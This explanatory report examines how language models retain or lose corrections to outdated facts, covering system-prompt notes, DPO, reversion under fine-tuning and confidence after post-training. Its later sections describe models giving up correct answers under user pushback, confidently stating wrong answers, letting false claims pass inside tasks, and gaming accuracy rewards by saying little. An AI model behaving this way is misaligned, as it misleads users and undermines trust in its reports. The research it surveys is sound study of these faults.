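Full Fact also tested different products. It used the models through interfaces for software developers, and two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. Google objected that few people use its AI this way and said its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. Both objections are reasonable, though Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact checks were already online.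 The choice of product can matter a lot. In a NewsGuard audit covered by Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time.

A chatbot can also avoid errors by refusing to answer. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after developers had added web search. Over the same year, they repeated false claims twice as often, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Some of that increase came from answering questions the older versions would have declined, so it does not show that search made the models worse at judging a claim.

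### Facts written into the system prompt

The simplest correction is to write the fact into the system prompt, which requires neither a search nor a change to the weights. For example, the November 9, 2026, version of Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, took office on January 20, 2025, and is the current president.

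The same prompt gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of January 2025, so these events happened just before it. But the training text contains only a few weeks of pages about the new president and years of pages about his predecessor, and the note makes up for that imbalance. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading such prompts as a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it not to. If so, earlier models had been getting the election wrong.

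A note like this reaches every user of the product as soon as the developer adds it. If the note contains a mistake, the developer can delete it and the model is as it was before, whereas editing a fact in the weights can also damage how a model weighs documents. The note adds little to the cost of running the model, because the server can cache the start of the prompt.

However, a note added to every conversation corrects only the facts it states and those the model can infer from them. A model given a note that Trump is president can infer that he commands the armed forces, but not whom he appointed as defense secretary. Notes on a thousand news events, at 50 tokens each, would add 50,000 tokens to every conversation, nearly all of them irrelevant to the user's question. A web search avoids this by selecting pages for each question.

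A note also goes out of date. If someone else became president and Anthropic did not update the prompt, the note would cause the error it was meant to prevent. Anthropic's notice in the same prompt about the export controls of June 2026 allows for this by telling Claude that things may have changed and to look for newer information when it can search.

The developer can write a general rule to cover everything the notes leave out. In 2024, France called a snap election that was missing from the training data of Anthropic's model, which ended in April. Anthropic responded by stating the cutoff more clearly in the system prompt and the product. In the Haiku 4.5 prompt, it also instructs the model not to confirm or deny events after January 2025 unless it can search. A model that followed this rule would not have denied Maduro's capture, but it would have needed a search to confirm it.

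The notes and rules apply only where the developer adds them. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) states that these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build on Claude. Those companies get the same model without the election note, unless they write their own.

Anthropic can remove a note when a newer model has learned the fact in training. It did so with Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.7 Prompt Tweaks Boost Safety and Tool Use*. Haiku 4.5 still had the election note in November 2026, two years after the election.

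## What post-training changes, and what would make a correction last

SFT and preference training usually change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. People often describe a chat model's assistant training as a layer on top of the base model, but that description better fits the election note in Claude's system prompt, which is separate from the weights. A change to the weights can still be shallow, making a wrong answer less likely to appear without replacing it.

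### Filters and weights

One of the six misconceptions Lin lists is that post-training puts a removable filter on a neutral core. One objection is that the core is not neutral, because the pretraining text reflects the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it. Another is that people confuse training with actual filters, which do exist.

Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. In the company's own app, separate software checks prompts and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply on a topic such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Downloading the weights avoids that software, but some of the censorship remains because it is in the weights themselves. Several groups have reduced it further. Some fine-tuned the model on factual answers to the blocked questions, while others edited or removed the weights most closely tied to censorship. They report that the model largely kept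 its other abilities.

So "layered on top" is wrong about where the change is, but the location doesn't determine how deep the change goes. Anyone with the base and post-trained versions of an open model such as Olmo 3 can calculate the difference between their weights and subtract it from the post-trained model to recover the base model exactly. This can't remove a single correction, because the difference mixes all of them together.

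### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) gave the thin-layer view its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. The LIMA team collected 1,000 varied prompts with answers in one consistent, helpful style, and fine-tuning on these alone produced a model that followed instructions well.

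Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim on Llama and Mistral models of several sizes. Scores on standard tests rose roughly as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples, and kept improving past a thousand. Suitable post-training also made the models better at using new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

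Part of this disagreement is about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with a quantity:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

The program can contain a compressed prompt, training examples or a small set of added weights. If a short program is enough, the model's weights must already hold most of what the task needs. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Without pretraining, the researchers could not get Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% with a program of any length, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%.

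Post-training made the same abilities much easier to reach. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best math score, whereas the post-trained models gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Some of that drop may have occurred because both models' post-training data included the practice problems for this test.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) had reached a less favorable result because it counted as superficial only what a change to the model's final layer could achieve, and math problems needed more. But there is no good reason to restrict the term to one layer, and changing only that layer produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did.

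The hypothesis holds up fairly well for skills such as arithmetic, at moderate levels of performance, but it is less informative about facts. A 545-byte program can draw out an ability already in the weights, but it could just as easily hold several facts the model has never seen, since a sentence naming a new minister takes less than 100 bytes. We therefore cannot tell from a program's length whether it brings out old knowledge or adds a little new knowledge, or whether an old answer is still in the weights.

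### Where facts sit before and after

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for facts inside base models and their post-trained versions. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved the numbers it computed at each layer and token. Then they gave it a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and swapped in the saved numbers one position at a time. If a swap moved the model's output from "false" toward "true", that position carried some of the relevant knowledge.

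The resulting maps were almost the same before and after post-training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, though the researchers set the weaker effects to zero before comparing the maps, which probably raised the correlation. Swapping numbers from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but swaps in the other direction often failed. Post-training evidently kept the old way of representing these facts and added new ones.

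They also found that the internal direction separating true statements from false ones hardly changed, while the direction linked to refusing harmful requests changed a lot. So post-training seems to alter refusals more deeply than factual knowledge. However, most of the statements covered facts like which country a city is in, which there was no reason for post-training to change. A corrected fact could also be stored in the same place as the error it replaced.

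### An old behavior that stayed in the weights

The clearest case of a behavior persisting after correction involves toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to reduce toxic output from GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights. They generated 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

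Part of each layer of the model consists of units called neurons, which together add

Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

to the computation. Here x is the list of numbers arriving at the neurons, and kᵢ is a list of weights that determines how strongly neuron i responds to it. The function σ turns negative responses into values close to zero, and vᵢ is what the neuron adds when it is active. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vᵢ made swear words and insults more likely. After DPO, those weights were still there, almost unchanged. The neurons had become less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted x.

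Suppose a toxic neuron's response, k · x, was 2 before DPO and is 0.2 afterward. The neuron now adds a tenth as much toxicity as before. Multiplying k by ten returns the response to 2. Lee and colleagues did this to seven neurons, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458, slightly above its original level. The model's general language quality stayed the same.

Their account of the mechanism later turned out to be incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Setting only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them lowered toxicity, and the others raised it. But the neurons' output weights barely changed in all four models,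 which supports the main finding that DPO left the source of the old behavior in place.

Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO itself is the reason, because it compares the new model with the old one and so discourages large changes. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not do this, so their result is weaker evidence about SFT than about DPO. The result also concerns a style of writing rather than a fact.

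### Suppression and overwriting

Suppression blocks an old answer but leaves what produced it in the weights, whereas overwriting changes what produced it. In the Canberra example, the model began with scores of 2 for Sydney, 1 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. If training raises Canberra's score to 4 but leaves Sydney's at 2, the old answer is only suppressed. Canberra now has a probability of 87%, so the model usually answers correctly. But if later training happens to bring Canberra's score back to 1, Sydney becomes the most likely answer again.

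If the correction had also lowered Sydney's score to 0, Canberra would still lead with 58% after the same loss. Before the loss, anyone who read only the answers would have seen little difference between the two corrections.

### Models that revert under further training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied what later training does to such changes. In one experiment, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on answers from later ones and later snapshots on answers from earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Later snapshots might fit any text better because they have had more training, so this is only modest evidence that models tend to return to their earlier behavior.

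Their other experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples were safer before the unsafe training but less safe after it. The same pattern appeared when they trained models on positive film reviews and then on negative ones. In further tests, scores initially dropped faster in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in versions of one model that had gone through more pretraining.

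Ji and colleagues explain this with an analogy to springs. When further training disturbs a model, they argue, the size of each earlier dataset multiplied by the loss of fit to that dataset is about the same:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Olmo 3 was trained on about 130 pretraining tokens for each post-training token. If the formula held exactly, a small disturbance would damage the model's fit to its post-training data 130 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. But the derivation depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers say that assumption still needs testing.

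Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that reversion also works in the other direction. After they fine-tuned models on bad behavior, a few steps of training on harmless answers removed most of it. So models' recent fine-tuning seems to be easy to undo, whether it made their behavior better or worse.

They also found that narrow training data made a correction less durable. In the simplest version of their theory, the force pulling a model back is

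−S · N₊ + (1 − S) · N₋

where S is the probability of a wanted answer. N₊ and N₋ measure how narrow the wanted and unwanted answers are, by summing the squares of the next-token probabilities within each group. If the wanted answers always continue with the same token, N₊ is 1. If they are spread evenly over ten tokens, it is 0.1. With S at 0.9 and N₋ at 0.1, the pull is −0.89 in the narrow case and −0.08 in the varied one.

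The researchers tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a mixture of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some examples in the later training do more damage than others, chiefly those where the model's predictions are furthest from the training target.

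Huang and colleagues trained models on a behavior, reversed it until the models scored about the same as they had at the start, and then trained them on it again. The longer the first round of training had been, the faster the behavior came back. The reversal had suppressed the behavior in the models' answers, but their weights still carried a trace of the first round. The researchers therefore advise against judging alignment by behavior alone.

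These experiments used base models of 2 to 8 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning and fairly little data, and none of them tested correcting a fact. If the results carry over, training on one sentence repeated many times would be the least durable way to update a model on who holds an office. A developer that trains a new base model loses the old correction however it was made, and has to rely on newer training text or run the correction again.

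### The patching argument

Critics of language models often describe their progress as a series of patches. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can correct only the errors that users, critics or testers notice.
2. Training on a reported error changes the answer without changing what caused it.
3. Similar questions that nobody reported will therefore still fail, and the training may create new errors elsewhere.

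*Verify, Then Trust*, an October 2025 Mind Matters essay, calls the patches Band-Aids. One example is a sentence that begins "John's mother had three children" and names two of them as Snap and Crackle. Chatbots used to name the third child Pop, after the cereal characters, but now they answer John. In another example, the writer asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a picture with a toothless driver and no elephants, and it drew four elephants and a driver with teeth. A year later the elephants were gone, but the driver still had teeth. This illustrates the argument well, since both errors involve the word "no" and only one went away.

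The essay doesn't show that anyone patched these errors, because a better model would also have stopped making them. It also misdescribes "mixture of experts" as a switch that sends math questions to separate math software. The term refers to a network that sends each token through only some of its own parts.

In 2020, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of questions that GPT-3 got wrong, sorted by type, such as physical, social and biological reasoning. The blogger Scott Alexander later retried six of the failed prompts on a newer version, which got four clearly right. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that developers had fixed some examples but none of the general problems. He also noted that nobody outside the company could check whether the published examples had gone into the training data. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested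 only failures, so he could not have seen any answers get worse. When Davis ran the full list, some answers had, and the improvement was smaller.

There is also evidence that models fail on variants of a problem. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a test by Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to simple math problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is still 190. In 2025, every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals. The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever's view that these models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

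Fine-tuning can also introduce new errors. Marcus (2025), in *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, even calling the telegraph a recent invention. Marcus concludes that developers will never be able to patch what is probably an endless list of vulnerabilities.

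The bird experiment supports the warning about new errors, but it undermines the claim that training changes only the reported answer. Distorting one narrow set of answers changed many others, because the same weights produce all of them. If the effects of bad examples can spread that far, the effects of good ones can too, but how far they spread and in which direction has to be measured in each case.

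Much of post-training, such as reinforcement learning on problems that software can check, doesn't start from complaints. The claim that developers fix only the errors someone has noticed is therefore also too strong, though it does describe the feedback button.

Later models have also solved many problems that no one could have reported beforehand. AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. GPT-5 avoided the errors GPT-4o made in Guo and colleagues' test with repeatedly replaced values, and users had probably not complained about that test. The patching argument is therefore no longer tenable as a general account of how models improve at reasoning.

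The view that corrections are only patches is more plausible for facts. A model that has learned to ignore irrelevant kiwis can also ignore irrelevant apples, but learning that one minister has resigned does not help it work out whether another has. Correcting one outdated fact in the weights, even perfectly, leaves the others outdated. Only a more general remedy, such as searching the web, can correct outdated facts that nobody has flagged.

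### How to tell a patch from a repair

The LessWrong essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* states that future models passing every test it describes will provide "zero evidence" of deeper ability, since laboratories could train on those tests. That is nearly right for the published tests, but correct answers to new questions of the same kind would provide evidence.

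One of the essay's own examples also suggests that models sometimes had the ability they seemed to lack. Several models failed to find the shortest solution to a sliding puzzle, and some made illegal moves. But after Claude answered a general question about how to solve such puzzles, it wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

A fair test would compare improvement on the reported questions with improvement on matched questions that nobody had published:

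transfer = gain on unreported questions / gain on reported questions

Suppose accuracy on the reported questions rises from 10% to 90%. If accuracy on the unreported ones rises from 10% to 14%, transfer is 0.05, which indicates a patch. If it rises to 74%, transfer is 0.8, and most of the problem is gone.

A single reported failure is a poor baseline, because people report questions that a model happened to get wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a user who reports a failure and tries again next month has a 60% chance of getting a correct answer, even if the model hasn't changed. Testers should therefore ask each question many times before and after the correction. They should also include questions the old model got right, to catch the backsliding that Davis described. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the corrected examples,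 but only the developer can do that for a closed model.

### Five tests of a lasting correction

Suppose a model names Anna Berg as a country's health minister, though Paul Lind replaced her in March. The developer then trains the model to answer "Paul Lind". Each row of the table describes a test for a different way the correction could fail.

| Test | What the tester does | What a lasting correction looks like |
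|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Asks who runs the health ministry, in many phrasings and several languages | Lind every time |
| Consequences | Asks whether Berg can still sign a new hospital rule | No, because Lind now holds the post |
| Related facts | Asks about Berg's career and the other ministers | Right answers stay right, and Berg is a former minister |
| Later training | Trains the model further on other text, then asks again | Still Lind |
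| Overwriting | Trains the model to name Berg again and counts the steps | Berg returns no faster than a minister from long ago |

A corrected model can pass the rewording test and still fail to apply the consequences of the correction. The small OLMo 2 model that van Adrichem and colleagues gave a new date stated the right year almost every time, but it rarely used verb tenses that matched that date. As with the election note, a test of consequences should cover only those that the model could infer.

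The test of related facts helps detect a correction that is too strong. If training makes "Berg" unlikely everywhere, the model may leave her out of a list of past ministers. Training has to change whom the model names as the current minister while preserving what it learned about Berg's years in office.

Later training should include old news as well as unrelated text, because real updates include both. A new web crawl is mostly old pages, many of which would still name Berg. Training on those pages might undo a correction that had survived training on math problems.

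To test whether the correction overwrote Berg's name, compare how quickly the model relearns it with how quickly it learns to name a minister who left office twenty years ago. A stranger's name would be a worse control, because Berg did hold the post, and a model that knows the post's history will relearn her name faster than a stranger's. If the model names Berg again after 5 training steps but takes 50 to name the earlier minister, the correction probably only suppressed her name.

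Not every correction needs to pass all five tests. A note in the system prompt only suppresses the old answer, which stays in the weights, but it may be the best choice for a fact that will change again next year. Someone who only asks the chatbot questions mostly needs the correction to hold when a question is reworded, its consequences to follow, and related facts to stay right. Whether the correction overwrites the old answer and survives later training matters more to a developer that keeps training the same weights, or to a company that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it.

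## What human feedback teaches a model about facts

When a chatbot names the wrong health minister, most people who notice can do little more than click a thumbs-down button or pick the better of two answers. Developers train models on these ratings, which come from both users and paid raters. A rating records only which answer someone preferred, so training on it can change how a model uses facts it already has, but is a poor way to teach it a new name.

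### From a click to a weight change

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who the health minister is, and it shows two answers, one naming Anna Berg and the other her successor, Paul Lind. The user picks Lind. The company stores the question, both answers and the choice, but the model's weights have not changed yet.

The developer then trains a reward model on many such choices, a procedure that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes as standard. This training raises Lind's score and lowers Berg's, but changes only the reward model's weights.

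The reinforcement learning that follows changes the chatbot's own weights, but its prompts may not include the question about the minister. The user's click is one of many thousands that shaped the scores, so it may affect the general style of the model's answers more than what the model says about Lind.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model, so a rater's choice directly affects the chatbot's weights. Updates can also be frequent. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment that adjusted the model after every 64 choices by simulated raters.

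A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets.

### How little a choice conveys

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. Singling out one name among 1,000 equally plausible ones takes about ten bits. The right name also has to appear in one of the two answers. If the model names Lind with probability p, the chance that at least one of two independent answers names him is

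1 − (1 − p)²

If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly each time, at least one of two independent answers will be right in 51% of comparisons, so raters will often have a right answer to pick. If the chance is 0.01%, a right answer will appear in only about one comparison in 5,000. In the rest, both answers are wrong, and the rater has to choose on other grounds, such as length or tone.

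A thumbs-down gives the model even less information. Suppose the model gives Berg 60%, another former minister 20%, and Lind 0.01%, with the rest spread over other names. Training cuts Berg to 10% and leaves the odds among the others unchanged, so their probabilities each grow by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The model's most likely answer is now the other former minister, which is also wrong, at 45%, while Lind has only 0.02%.

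What ratings can teach a model therefore depends on what is already in its weights. If the model is fairly likely to produce the right name, ratings can teach it to choose that name. If it isn't, they can teach it to answer "I don't know" or run a search, provided that some of its answers do this and raters prefer them to a confident guess. That would help the user, but Lind's name would still be missing from the weights.

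Ratings can also teach a model to sound better, because raters often reward a fluent, detailed answer without checking its facts, and to repeat what raters believe. Suppose 80% of raters wrongly think that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and choose answers that say so. A reward model that fits their choices will score the myth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points above the truth. Hiring more raters from the same population makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't correct the error. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot toward the myth, even if it used to give the right answer.

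A rater who writes out the correct answer does supply the missing fact, and the developer can fine-tune the model on that answer. However, training a model on facts it doesn't know can cause other errors.

### More confidence, right or wrong

Post-training can also change how probable a model's wrong answers are. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

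p̄ = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(1/T)

A name made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92 scores 0.954, just above the 0.95 threshold for a confident answer.

The base version of Mistral-7B gave 97 confident wrong answers, and the post-trained version gave 1,366, or 14 times as many. Across the five pairs, the increase ranged from 10 to 35 times. Confident right answers also increased, from 2,378 to 4,133 for Mistral-7B. The base model was therefore wrong in 4% of its confident answers, about the error rate expected for answers given a probability of 95% or more, while the post-trained model was wrong in 25%.

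The researchers also followed Tülu 3, an open assistant that Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 8B, through each stage of its training. The middle columns show percentages of all questions, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
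| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose almost fourteenfold because the model gave about four times as many confident answers as before, and its confident answers were about three times as likely to be wrong.

Human ratings cannot be the whole cause, since confident errors had already quadrupled after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no ratings. The SFT loss rewards a model for putting all its probability on the example's answer, whether or not the model had any basis for it. In a second series, built on Mistral-7B, the number of confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is probably an artifact, because the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and ordinary words with many possible alternatives lowered its average probability.

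To test whether chat formatting caused the effect, Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models plain prompts without it. The models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. But removing the formatting eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B, which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of it. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompts included two worked examples and the plain prompts had none. Still, post-training probably taught the models to respond to the formatting this way, so training remains the likely source of the increase.

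Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why DPO would add to the problem. For each pair of answers, DPO lowers the loss

−ln σ(β · Δ)

where Δ measures how far training has moved the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). When β · Δ is 0, the loss is 0.69. At 2 it is 0.13, and at 4 it is 0.02. It never reaches zero, so training always has a reason to widen the gap. If the pair concerns a novelist the model knows nothing about, there is no knowledge to strengthen, and the model may only learn to commit to a name.

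They tested a version of DPO that caps the gap, with a lower cap when the model is uncertain. After eight passes through the same data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the capped version, and its accuracy was 43.8% and 47.6% respectively. But after a single pass the two versions differed by only 39 errors, so the cap helps mainly when training is long. The theorem shows that the pressure never stops, but it doesn't show that the pressure does much damage in an ordinary run.

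When the post-trained models were confidently wrong about common trivia, the first token of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among all possible tokens. For PopQA's obscure subjects, its median rank was 16 in Qwen3-8B and 42 in Mistral-7B. When the researchers had Mistral-7B answer such questions again with some randomness, it gave the right answer only 7% of the time. By the formula above, a pair of its answers to these questions would include a right one at most 14% of the time, so raters would mostly be choosing between two wrong answers.

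The exact multiples are unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists 1,366 confident errors for post-trained Mistral-7B and another lists 1,630, and the tables also differ on whether post-training lowered or raised accuracy. Still, every version of the main comparison shows at least a tenfold increase. The models had only 7 to 14 billion weights, and the questions called for a name or a short phrase. Software graded the answers by matching strings, which can mark an unusual spelling as an error, but two human annotators confirmed 493 of 500 sampled errors.

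The same general pattern appears in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Post-training made the models favor their top answer over the runner-up 2 to 20 times as strongly, but accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets.

Users normally don't see these probabilities, so the change matters most to software that uses them to decide when to withhold an answer or ask a person. Asking the model to check itself is no substitute. Huang and colleagues tried five remedies that don't change the model's weights, including repeated sampling and asking the model to review its answer. None removed more than 8.3% of confident errors. When asked to review its answers, one Tülu 3 model withdrew nearly all of the correct ones in the test.

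### False claims that models let pass

A model can also have a fact and fail to use it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 false claims from 21 fields. They presented each claim first by itself and then inside a routine work request that included background, a required output format and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. Another language model judged whether each response corrected the claim.

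All eight models corrected at least 80% of the claims presented alone. When the claims it had corrected appeared inside a task, GPT-5.1 failed to correct 90% of them. This rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the lowest of the eight. Four of the models exceeded 80%.

These numbers probably overstate how often this happens in practice. The models were told not to add comments, so some of the failures came from following that instruction. The researchers also tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and they appear to have counted a failure if the model let the claim pass in any of them. A model that misses an error in one request out of five has an 89% chance of missing it at least once in ten tries. Still, missing one in five would be a serious problem for someone who relies on the model to draft a report.

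To support the idea that the models recognize the errors, Chen and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-9B internally. The model's surprise at each false claim was almost the same with and without the task (a correlation of 0.96). This is weak evidence because surprise depends largely on the wording, which didn't change. An experiment that left the model's weights unchanged supports the idea better. They computed the average difference between the model's internal numbers when it corrected a claim and when it complied, then added that difference to those numbers while it worked on the tasks. This raised its correction rate from 0% to 58%. Since no training took place, the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed.

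Human feedback may not fix this fault, even though the right answer is available to the model, because a rater comparing two drafts of a report has to notice the false claim first. A rater who misses it may well prefer the draft that completes the task without an awkward note about an error. Chen and colleagues attribute the fault to the models' training to follow instructions, which is plausible, though they didn't compare models from before and after that training.

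### Rewards that check the facts

A developer doesn't have to rely on raters to spot errors. Software can compare answers with a reference or with documents it retrieves, and reward the model accordingly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering, so answering pays only if

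p > c / (1 + c)

When c is 3, the model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. When c is 0, as in ordinary training on math problems, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. This may explain part of the rise in confident errors during Tülu 3's last training stage. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) cites earlier work that documented a "hallucination tax" from reinforcement learning, and evidence that reasoning models can hallucinate more than other models even as they get better at their tasks.

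Long answers are harder to reward because they contain many claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two existing designs, a graded score for factuality and a pass-or-fail check of the answer against retrieved documents. If nine out of ten claims are right, a graded score might be 0.9, but a strict pass-or-fail check would give 0. The strict check therefore gives the model a reason to leave out claims it is unsure of.

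If the reward depends only on accuracy, the model can also score well by writing almost nothing. The graded design therefore adds rewards for detail and relevance. *From Refuse to Richness* uses a checklist of the information a good answer to each question should cover. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) rewards individual steps of the model's reasoning about factual questions after checking them against a collection of texts.

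These designs solve the problem of raters who believe a myth, because the evidence comes from a source other than the rater. But each design still produces only a score, which can't make a true statement more likely until the model has produced it. A model that never names Lind on its own will never be rewarded for naming him, unless it can search.

The most detailed evidence that such training reduces factual errors comes from physics. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on problems whose answers a program could check. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on new problems of the same kind from 39% to 54%.

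They then looked at failed attempts on the 20 problems where the model had improved most. A larger model labeled each error as factual, mathematical, logical or a mistake in writing the final code. Factual errors included misremembered physics, such as getting the sign wrong when squaring a standard matrix, but also misreading the problem or contradicting an earlier result. Major factual errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per failed attempt, while the other three types stayed about as frequent. Failed attempts also fell, from 1,378 to 480, so total major factual errors dropped from about 810 to 180. SFT on a stronger model's solutions lowered the rate less, from 0.51 to 0.44 on the 20 problems where it helped most.

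Choosing the most improved problems makes the gains look larger than they were overall. The rate per failed attempt could also have fallen because the problems still unsolved were the ones with difficult algebra. The reward came from the program rather than from human ratings, so the study shows what checked answers can do but doesn't test the effect of human approval.

Other figures from the study suggest that the model mostly learned to use what it already had. Before training, only 39% of attempts on the new problems succeeded, but the model solved 66% of the problems at least once in five tries. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate for single attempts by 15 points, but the rate for five tries by only 6. This fits how training compares answers, since a reward works best when the right answer already turns up fairly often.

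### When approval is the reward

Ratings measure approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting behavior sycophancy, meaning that the model changes its answer to suit the user without any new evidence. Many attribute it to training on human preferences, but experiments from 2026 suggest that the cause is more complicated.

Yao and colleagues traced two behaviors to different stages of training. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, base models already leaned toward it, more so if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a model had answered correctly and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, while post-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative,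 the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

Even so, preference training was not always the cause. Tülu 3 gave in most often after SFT, and DPO made it give in somewhat less often. OLMo 2 gave in more often after each training stage.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found that, in most series of models, models gave in to a user's disagreement before post-training began. The study tested 741 snapshots from 30 series on short moral stories, writing the model's first verdict for it and then having the user disagree. In OLMo 3 7B, the disagreement raised the chance of a reversed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points after 2,000 steps of midtraining, which had introduced instruction-style text. Between the base model and the released model, the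 effect typically rose or fell by about 11 points.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model may abandon a verdict researchers wrote for it more easily than its own correct answer, and moral judgments are not facts. Many base models have also seen instruction-style text before post-training starts. So training on human approval probably isn't what first makes a model give in to users, but it can make the tendency worse.

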